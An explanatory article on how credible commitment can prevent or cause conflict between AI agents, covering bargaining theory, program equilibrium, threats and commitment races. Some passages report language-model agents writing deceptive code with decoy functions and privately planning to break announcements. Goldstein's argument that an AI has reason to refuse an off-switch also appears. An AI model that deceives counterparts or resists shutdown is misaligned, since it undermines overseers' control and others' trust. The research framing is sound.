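# How Credible Commitment Can Both Prevent and Cause Conflict Between AI Agents

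## What credible commitment is and why AI might change it

A credible commitment binds a party to a course of action and gives others good reason to expect that the party will follow through. Future AI systems may be able to make far more credible commitments than people or states can. This could let rivals make peaceful deals that mistrust now prevents, but it could also make threats believable and lock two parties into incompatible demands.

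*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on the problem for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. The agenda first appeared as a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in December 2019; LessWrong's *Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* page dates the section on rational agency to 22 December. The Center's website dates the complete document to January 2020. The forum posts present it as the agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation because the group adopted its present name only on 6 March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

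The agenda's aim is to find technical and political ways to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among "transformative" AI systems, meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in a preface to the forum posts that it was motivated by concern that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. War and extortion destroy value on almost any view, so people who don't share that priority still have reason to care about the problem. Clifton expected AI to change how powerful actors deal with one another by changing their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model each other. Self-modification and modelling matter here mostly because they affect commitment.

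### Commitment and credibility

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey that Clifton co-wrote, that an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or would leave the actor much worse off. For Clifton, credibility is about whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says.

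Being committed to an action is different from being believed to be committed. If a driver playing chicken removes the steering wheel in the dark, the other driver can't see it and so won't be influenced by it. A good liar can convince others of a commitment that doesn't exist. Hammond and colleagues count a commitment as credible when others believe it, whereas Clifton requires that they have a reason to believe it. The stricter definition is more useful for AI because much of the dispute is about what evidence one system could show another.

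Words alone are usually poor evidence of what someone will do. Suppose a buyer promises to pay after delivery and will never deal with the seller again. Once the goods arrive, the buyer gains nothing by paying. The seller can work this out in advance and so never ships the goods, although both wanted the sale. Game theorists formalise this reasoning with two concepts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A subgame perfect equilibrium also requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that play could reach, which rules out plans that a player would abandon when it was time to carry them out.

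Clifton notes several ways people get around this. Those who meet repeatedly can build a record of keeping their word. People also have dispositions that override narrow calculation. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People commonly refuse unfair splits even though refusing costs them money. Finally, a party can remove its option of backing out, or attach a penalty to it, and let the other side see that it has done so.

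### Why rational parties should settle, and why they sometimes fight

Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. However a war would divide what they are fighting over, both would do better to agree on that division beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

In a simple example, two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war over it with probability 60%, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both better off than fighting. The range is 20 wide, which is the sum of the two sides' war costs. The puzzle is why two states that can both calculate this range would ever fail to agree on a split within it.

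Fearon found three answers that hold even when leaders are rational. The first is private information, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose B has weapons that A does not know about and puts its chance of winning at 75%. B expects 65 from war while A still expects 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. B could tell A about the weapons, but A has little reason to believe it, because B would gain from making the same claim without them. Showing the weapons might ruin their military value.

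Commitment problems are the second answer. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% next year. If B fights now, its expected payoff is 30. If B settles, A can reopen the question next year, when war would be worth 80 to A, and B can then hope for 20 at most. Leaving aside what the territory yields in the meantime, B does better by attacking now. A would gladly promise never to reopen the deal, but nothing holds A to that promise, so they fight even though neither is mistaken about anything.

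Fearon's remaining answer is that some stakes may be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He doubts that this explains much in practice, because states can compensate each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. He mentions Mafia families who drew lots for construction contracts to avoid wars among themselves.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation at all. If the territory cannot be split, A and B can hold a lottery that awards all of it to A with probability 60% and to B with probability 40%. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, against 50 and 30 from war, with the same odds and no destruction. Clifton gives a version suited to AI, in which both sides trust a simulator of the war and let a single simulated run decide who gets the territory. (Later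 work on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off however they would otherwise have bargained, builds on similar substitutions.)

After the draw, the loser holds nothing and could still go to war for an expected payoff of 50 if it is A or 30 if it is B. The lottery therefore helps only if both sides are bound by its result. Powell compares it to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On this view, the two rationalist explanations of war are private information and commitment problems.

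Powell also gave reasons to think that commitment problems had received too little attention. Private information explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of the other's strength and resolve. He found that a large, rapid shift in power underlies several kinds of commitment problem. The sides fight when the value of war to one of them rises in one period by more than peace would save. In the example above, the value of war to A rises by 30, while peace saves only 20. If A's chance of winning had risen to just 75%, the increase would have been 15 and the two could have settled.

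If AI systems could bind themselves reliably, they could remove one of the two main reasons rational parties fight. The other, private information, would remain, except where the tools that make a commitment visible also reveal what each side knows.

### The game of Chicken

Many of the arguments about commitment use a simpler model. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each chooses whether to yield or to dare. Clifton uses these payoffs, with A's given first:

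| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Mutual yielding is safe but unstable, since either driver gains 1 by daring against an opponent who yields. In the two equilibria without randomness, one driver dares and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Let *q* be the probability that B dares. Yielding then gives A an average of −*q*, and daring gives (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. A is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at *q* = 0.1. By symmetry, A also dares a tenth of the time. They crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and each expects −0.1. The entire loss comes from crashes, because the drivers' payoffs sum to zero in every other outcome.

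If each player lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, by the same calculation each would dare 1% of the time and they would crash once in 10,000 plays. In theory, then, higher stakes produce more caution, but only if both players randomise at the right rate. Real players may never settle on the same equilibrium. If A expects the equilibrium where B yields, and B expects the one where A yields, both dare and they crash.

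The ability to bind oneself and be believed changes the game in two ways. First, if A visibly throws out its steering wheel, B must choose between −1 and −10 and will yield, so A gets 1 instead of the −0.1 it had expected. B can reason the same way, so each has a motive to commit first (a commitment race), and if both throw out their wheels at once, both get −10. Second, A can make a conditional commitment, which depends on what the other player does or has committed to. For example, A can commit to yielding provided that B is bound to yield too. If B accepts, both get 0, which is better than the −0.1 each expects from randomising.

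### Why AI systems might commit better than people

People and states depend mostly on outside help to make their commitments credible. Courts enforce contracts, and Clifton cites work suggesting that enforceable contracts made large gains from trade possible. But no court has the power to enforce a treaty between states. Courts also enforce only some kinds of commitment. They will hold a builder to a contract, but they typically won't let an extortionist arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. Software that enforced whatever its owner wrote into it would enforce both kinds of commitment unless someone added a restriction.

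Clifton describes several ways an AI system might do without outside enforcement, but only as possibilities. The simplest is to show its code. Another program could then, in principle, read the code or run a copy of it on test cases to see what it does, whereas nobody can inspect a human mind to check whether a promise is sincere. Theorists study an idealized form of this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts.

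Self-modification is another way for an AI system to commit. A person who promises to resist a temptation still feels it when the time comes, whereas an AI system might be able to rewrite its own goals or decision procedure so that breaking the promise no longer appeals to it. It could also build a successor that will carry out the agreed policy and give it control of the relevant resources, so changing its mind later would make no difference.

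Computers can also carry out contracts themselves, as when a program releases a payment once a stated condition holds. Cryptography could help check these contracts. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a system might prove that its program contains a certain rule while keeping the rest secret. Hammond and colleagues add that AI agents could act as commitment devices for their owners, following conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract. They also suggest that an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, a promise people would struggle to keep because they cannot forget at will. They expect demand for such systems because credible commitments are so useful for cooperation, but they call the ability "dual-use" because it is also useful for extortion.

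### Reasons for doubt

Much of this assumes that one system can understand another by inspecting it. Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a huge array of learned numbers. A rival could have all of those numbers and still not know how the system would behave in a crisis. Clifton therefore links the credibility of an AI system's commitments to how well others can interpret the system. He also suggests that if systems become more opaque over time, they may have reason to make commitments early, while their overseers can still interpret them well enough to believe those commitments.

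AI systems also lack some signals that people have. Visible anger can warn an opponent that a person will retaliate even if doing so hurts them, and the warning is credible partly because anger is hard to fake. AI systems have no evolved equivalent, and angry text is easy to produce.

Even perfectly legible code does not prove that an agent will act on it. In Clifton's example, two robots each press a button to choose whether to cooperate. Each can show the other a program that outputs "cooperate", but that does not prove that the output controls the robot's finger. A system could also display one program and run another, or make a commitment while keeping the ability to rewrite it later. Clifton suggests that physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs might help with such problems. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that mutual transparency between agents had yet to find practical applications,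 despite two decades of theory on programs that read each other.

AI may also make commitment problems harder, even as it supplies better tools for solving them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He expects sudden jumps in AI capability to produce the kind of power shift that makes bargains collapse. Some obvious bargains would themselves shift power. If an AI system agrees to an off-switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so it has reason to refuse even when the other terms are good. Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems facing humans, but it also applies to two AI systems that improve at different speeds.

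Lastly, an agent that can bind itself may not want to. Clifton observes that a rational agent may hesitate to commit to a plan if it suspects that the model of the world behind the plan is wrong. Decision theory has no settled account of how such an agent should weigh the bargaining advantage of committing against the risk of committing to the wrong plan.

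## How commitment makes cooperation possible

### When the stronger side cannot bind itself

Suppose the territory is again worth 100 and war costs each side 10, but A is the side in decline. A would win a war with probability 0.6 today and only 0.2 tomorrow. War is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B today, but tomorrow it would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to A and 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to B. B would then accept no less than 70 in a settlement, leaving A with at most 30. Like B in the earlier example, A does better by attacking now.

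B loses from this too. A 60/40 split would leave each side 10 better off than war, but nothing would make B keep to it tomorrow. If B could make the split permanent, A would have no reason to attack, so B would gain 10 from being able to give up its future advantage. B could even promise less than 60, because any binding promise that leaves A with more than 50 would prevent the war.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested whether people behave this way. The causes of war are hard to separate in historical records, so Quek ran laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of commitment problems from that of private information. Commitment problems made conflict much more common. Private information made no significant difference, but Quek tested it only where power was shifting, so it may still matter elsewhere. Quek also studied Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War to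 check whether the main result was realistic, and found that they fit it.

### Promises with conditions

Cooperation can also fail when power is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Clifton uses these payoffs, with A's given first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

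A gains 1 by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get −2, although both would get −1 if they cooperated.

Suppose A can visibly bind itself before B chooses. If A commits to cooperating no matter what, B gets −1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so B defects and A gets −3, which is worse than if A had made no commitment. If A commits to defecting, both players still get −2. Neither commitment helps A here, although binding itself to a single action could help it in Chicken.

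A does better by committing to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect otherwise. B then gets −1 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects, so it cooperates.

Cooperation through commitment is harder to arrange when both players make conditional promises and act at the same time. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that if both promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both promises. In the paper's example, two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

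Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. They imagine a divorcing couple whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, so every pairing has exactly one outcome. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate.

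### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make this kind of commitment without legal enforcement. Tennenholtz (2004) showed how in *Program Equilibrium*, using a program game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. His program compares its own text with the other player's program, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

If A and B both submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets −1. If A submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects. A then gets −2 if its new program defects and −3 if it cooperates. Both are worse than −1, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. The program avoids circularity because it only compares the two texts and never has to predict what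 the other program will do.

That simplicity also makes exact matching fragile. If two programmers both want to cooperate but write the same rule slightly differently, even by an extra space or a renamed variable, their programs will defect against each other. It therefore works only if the two sides have already agreed on the text. Even then, they could get stuck in mutual defection, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

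*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise works out what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further. The rest copy it, so both players cooperate. Suppose each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0. If the small probability is 1%, a program that always defects gets 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98 against Oesterheld's program, when it would have got −1 by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

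Other programs look for proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

The outcome is less obvious when two copies of DupocBot meet, since each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. Andrew Critch and co-authors showed in 2022 that the two copies cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. One can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, the programs will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that a system able to prove this conditional statement can also prove that the programs cooperate, so the proof they are searching for exists.

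Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other, which is closer to the likely position of real AI systems. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulations where successful programs spread through a population.

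### How much commitment can achieve

Tennenholtz extended his construction well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. All the players submit a program that follows an agreed plan if the texts match and punishes anyone who submits a different text. Kalai and colleagues proved a more complete result for games with two players, which they call a commitment folk theorem. ("Folk theorem" is the usual name for similar results about repeated games.)

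The theorem applies to any outcome of the game, including a lottery over several outcomes, that gives each player at least the payoff it can secure even when the other does its worst. With a rich enough set of commitment devices, some equilibrium produces exactly that outcome's payoffs. The devices are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without committing. Agreeing to the plan is worthwhile because a player who refuses faces the other's punishment and can get no more than the payoff it could have secured anyway.

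The lotteries matter when only one side can have the prize. In one of the paper's examples, two players get 2 each if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. When the players randomize separately, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 3.125 each. If they toss a coin to decide which one of them fights, each can expect 5.

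The players can toss the coin without a referee. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to choose the winner. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other can't bias the result. The devices then carry out the outcome, which makes it binding, as Powell's lottery over the territory needed to be.

The theorem covers unequal deals as well as fair ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself −2. Mutual cooperation qualifies, and so does a deal in which B always cooperates and A defects a quarter of the time, which gives A an expected −0.75 and B an expected −1.5. B is still better off than under mutual defection, so if A has committed to accepting nothing less, B's best reply is to go along. Both this deal and mutual cooperation are efficient, meaning neither player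 could get more without the other getting less.

The same happens with the territory. Commitment devices can enforce any split that both sides prefer to war, which means any split that gives A between 50 and 70. A would like to get 69, and B would like to give A only 51. Even when both trust that an agreement will last, they still have to agree on a split.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need to coordinate because there are so many equilibria. They picture a buyer and seller in a real estate office with a huge stack of possible contracts, none of which takes effect unless both sign it. They expect that the two could usually settle on a contract by talking first. That is plausible if both mainly want a sale, but less so if each can commit to their preferred terms before talking, because those commitments may conflict.

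The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* relaxes this assumption by adding devices that reveal private information conditionally. Such a device might let a state with secret weapons disclose them only to a rival that has committed not to exploit the information. The paper proves a similar theorem and gives conditions under which the outcome is fully efficient.

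### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can write programs for games of this kind. They first checked whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled variable and function names.

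They then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their color. The agents played ten matches in each run and could rewrite their programs between matches after reading their opponent's previous code. The researchers told one group of agents simply to maximize their score, another to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third that they could deceive their opponents.

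The agents with permission to deceive made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code. They were also the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead, according to another language model that classified the programs. But they did not do much better than their opponents. Agents with cooperative instructions lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent chose coins by a fixed rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and pick the best reply, while hiding the simulation behind a decoy function that looked like an ordinary rule for chasing coins. The finished program ran the simulation but had no decoy. Still, the plan points to a weakness in relying on readable code, because an agent that knows others will read its program can write it to mislead them.

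Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which types of agent with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

A separate test addressed the fragility of exact matching more directly. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would analyze an opponent's code and cooperate if it seemed similar. Pairs of programs written without coordination then played ten matches of 20 rounds each. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and when both had cooperated in the previous round, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases.

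These results are weaker evidence for program games than they may appear. The prompt suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs might have cooperated without learning much from each other's code. Repeated play can also sustain cooperation without binding commitments. In the experiments with Kimi K2, the programs used their opponents' code much less after the first match, as the agents came to rely on the history of play.

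*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with binding arrangements by testing six newer models in four games where self-interest works against cooperation. All the models consistently defected when they played once with no added mechanism. The researchers then tried repeated play, reputations, mediators and contracts. Mediators and contracts worked best, and the benefit of repetition fell drastically when the models kept changing partners.

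A mediator resembles Tennenholtz's program. Players know its rules in advance and can let it choose for them. It could, for example, cooperate if both players delegate and defect for anyone who delegates alone. A contract instead changes the payoffs. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If they sign a contract requiring a lone defector to pay the other player 2, defecting always yields 1 and cooperating always yields 2, so both cooperate. The experiment enforced these arrangements automatically, so it tested how models use binding agreements but not how rival systems would create them.

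In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own contracts in a game that combined bargaining with moving towards a goal. Some contracts were compiled into code, while others were written in ordinary language and needed interpretation. The agents could achieve better cooperative outcomes with contracts than with regular trading.

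Announcements without enforcement are much less reliable. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three frontier models form a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, models had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, which led to payoff differences that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

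## How commitment makes threats and clashing demands possible

### Threats

If A can bind itself to keep a promise, it can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Clifton models this with a Threatener that demands something, such as resources, and a Target that can give in or resist. Target's payoff comes first:

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
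| **Target resists** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Target gives in, it transfers 5 to Threatener. Value is lost only if Threatener carries out the threat, which lowers Target's payoff by 10 and Threatener's by 2.

Without commitment, the threat is empty. Once Target has refused, carrying it out would lower Threatener's payoff by 2 and could no longer change Target's answer, so Threatener does better to drop the threat and get 0. Target foresees this and refuses. Carrying out the threat is therefore not part of any subgame perfect equilibrium.

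Commitment removes Threatener's option of dropping the matter. Target must now choose between −5 for giving in and −10 for resisting, so it gives in. Target doesn't need to be sure that the commitment is real. If Target loses nothing when a threat is abandoned, its expected loss from resisting is 10 times the probability that Threatener goes ahead. Giving in is better once that probability passes one half.

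Making threats can also benefit Threatener when Target will probably refuse. If Target gives in with probability *p*, threatening yields 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At *p* = 0.3, Threatener carries out 70% of its threats, which is the worst outcome for both sides, but still gains 0.1 on average. Target loses 8.5 on average.

Target can also use commitment defensively. If Threatener learns in time that Target has bound itself to resist, Threatener would lose 2 by making a threat, so it makes none. But if both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, Threatener has to carry out the threat. Clifton notes that, as in Chicken, the two can also reach this outcome just by expecting different equilibria.

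In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as "Dead Hand", to make nuclear retaliation nearly automatic even if a strike killed its leaders. Most accounts say that a crew in a bunker still had to give the final launch order. A system like this can reduce the pressure on leaders to fire at the first warning, since retaliation no longer depends on their survival. But the more automatic it is, the harder it is to stop after a false alarm. It also deters only those who know about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret.

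### Tying one's own hands

The same tactic works when the only threat is to walk away. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its options. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and get nothing if they don't agree. A signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party 100 if it ever accepts less than 80. A would lose money by accepting 70, and B knows it, so B must choose between 20 and nothing.

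Politicians can do something similar by making demands in public. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives the example of a dispute in India over an anti-corruption bill. The activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands before either knew which way public opinion would go. Hazare attracted enormous support and would have lost credibility by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down. If both sides had turned out to have a lot to lose, they might have stayed deadlocked.

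Vincent Crawford built a formal model of this gamble in 1982. As Dutta describes it, two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than is available, each player privately learns how large a penalty they would suffer for backing down, then decides whether to do so. Each hopes to be stuck with their own demand while the other is free to concede. Crawford showed that rational players can fail to agree this way. When a large penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, because an aggressive demand is a safer gamble when the other side will probably be able to retreat.

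In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found an even stronger tendency towards conflict. In their model, each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. Suppose again that A and B are dividing 100. If only one is committed, the other concedes, and if neither is, they split evenly.

- If B makes no attempt, A gets 50 by holding back too. By trying to commit to taking everything, it gets 100 with probability *q* and 50 otherwise.
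- If B does try, A expects 50(1 − *q*) by holding back and 50(1 − *q*²) by trying, which is more.

Both sides therefore try to commit, as long as trying costs little enough. With probability *q*², both succeed and get nothing. If *q* is 0.5, this happens 25% of the time and each side expects 37.5. If *q* is 0.9, it happens 81% of the time and each expects 9.5. Each would have received 50 if neither had tried, so more reliable commitment makes both worse off here. When attempts never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes: the first side takes everything, the second side takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict.

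Dutta showed that this bleak result depends on how commitment works. In his model, as in Crawford's, players choose whether to back down, but they first learn each other's costs of doing so. A greedy demand then makes the opponent more likely to hold out, because it leaves them less to gain by conceding. If the costs can fall anywhere in a range and each side observes them with a little noise, disagreement disappears when both face the same cost, or when their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. But if backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole prize, disagreement can always happen in equilibrium.

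A politician's costs probably fall within a range. An AI system that has rewritten its own goals or handed control to a successor with fixed instructions may be closer to the all-or-nothing case, where disagreement is harder to rule out.

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let responders in an ultimatum game commit to rejecting low offers before they heard any. The responders took advantage of this, but less than theory predicted. This restraint may extend to people generally, but AI systems may not share it.

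### Commitment races

If committing first gives an advantage, each party has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this is a particular danger for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents interact, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

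An agent can be "first" to commit if it settles on its commitment before learning about the other agent's, and the other agent learns of that commitment before making its own. The first agent need not commit earlier in time. Two AI systems that have never met could be racing to commit first in this sense if each expects the other to study it later.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

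These standards can lead to different divisions even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource and get nothing without a deal. A values every unit equally. B does too up to 50 units, but has no use for more. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, each is demanding more than the other considers fair, and both have committed to fighting agents that do this.

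The Center on Long-Term Risk gave a simpler example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but it takes time for either to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before discovering that they add up to 120%.

Whether the gamble makes sense for an agent depends on how likely it thinks the other is to lock in. Suppose A and B would split 100 evenly if neither locked in, and would both get nothing if their demands clashed. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B locking in a demand for 60. A expects 60(1 − *p*) if it locks in the same demand, or 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) if it waits and accepts whatever B leaves. Locking in is better if *p* is below 20%. If each thinks the other has only a 10% chance of locking in, both lock in and get nothing, because they misjudged each other even though they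 calculated correctly.

### Why conditional commitments can still clash

The AIs could avoid this clash if each demanded 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why A might refuse to add that exception. If B knows that A will retreat on seeing a high demand, B has a strong incentive to make one.

Programs that can read each other do not escape this problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both choose the same slot:

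| Choices | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 could submit a stubborn program that always chooses slot 1, or a flexible program that chooses slot 2 if the other program always chooses slot 2, and slot 1 otherwise. Player 2 has the same two options with the slots reversed.

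A stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible opponent and 0 against another stubborn one. A flexible program gets 1 against a stubborn opponent but 0 against another flexible one, because each detects that the other is not stubborn and so sticks to its own slot. If these are the only choices, a stubborn program does better on average whenever the opponent has more than a one in four chance of being flexible. If both players believe the chance is that high, they submit stubborn programs and miss the meeting, although slot 3 would have given each of them 1.

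Each player has done the best it can given its beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. Much of the earlier work on programs that read each other looked for equilibria in which the players correctly anticipate one another. Those results show that good outcomes are possible, but not how players would come to expect the same one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want the same improvement and only need a safe way to reach it, whereas in the Scheduling Game, each player has a different favorite among the good outcomes. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people often overlook this difference. Greater capability may help AI systems cooperate when they agree on the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on how to divide the gains.

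### The two effects of transparency

Clifton points out that transparency could make a commitment race either safer or more dangerous. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device, and can respond before it is finished. But transparency can also encourage commitments, since throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken is worthwhile only if the other driver sees it.

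Others have time to object or negotiate if they can see an AI preparing to commit, but if they can see only the finished commitment, transparency mainly benefits whoever commits first. In the 60% example, instant verification would prevent both AIs from locking in their demands unless they did so at exactly the same moment. The slower AI would see the other's demand and accept 40%, which avoids a fight but gives both a reason to commit faster next time.

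Each side also wants the other to see its commitments, but doesn't want to see the other's. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't be intimidated by an opponent who throws out the steering wheel. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither sees the warning that would make it swerve.

### Would advanced AI avoid these clashes?

The case for expecting such clashes depends on three disputable premises: that committing first is an advantage, that some parties commit before they can check what others have done, and that commitments cannot be undone.

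Committing first to a demand helps an agent only if the other side gives way, and some people expect capable agents to refuse. DiGiovanni describes a common proposal to make fair demands and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose an even split of 100 is fair, but A demands 60. If B accepts 80% of the time, and both get nothing when it refuses, A gets 48 on average, less than the 50 it would have got by asking for an even split. B loses 40 each time it refuses, but if it is known for refusing, other agents have no reason to make greedy demands.

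DiGiovanni replies that this solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone follows the same policy, or if the other side adjusts its demands in response. B cannot be sure that A will adjust. B chose its policy without regard to A's to avoid being exploited, and A may have done the same. Kokotajlo's two AGIs went to war because each refused to be bullied. Even agents that accept the same theory of rational choice might model the situation differently, have learned from different opponents, or disagree about what is fair.

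Refusal therefore weakens this premise without removing it. Moving first won't work against an agent already known to refuse, but an agent that expects to meet enough others who give in may still think the risk worthwhile.

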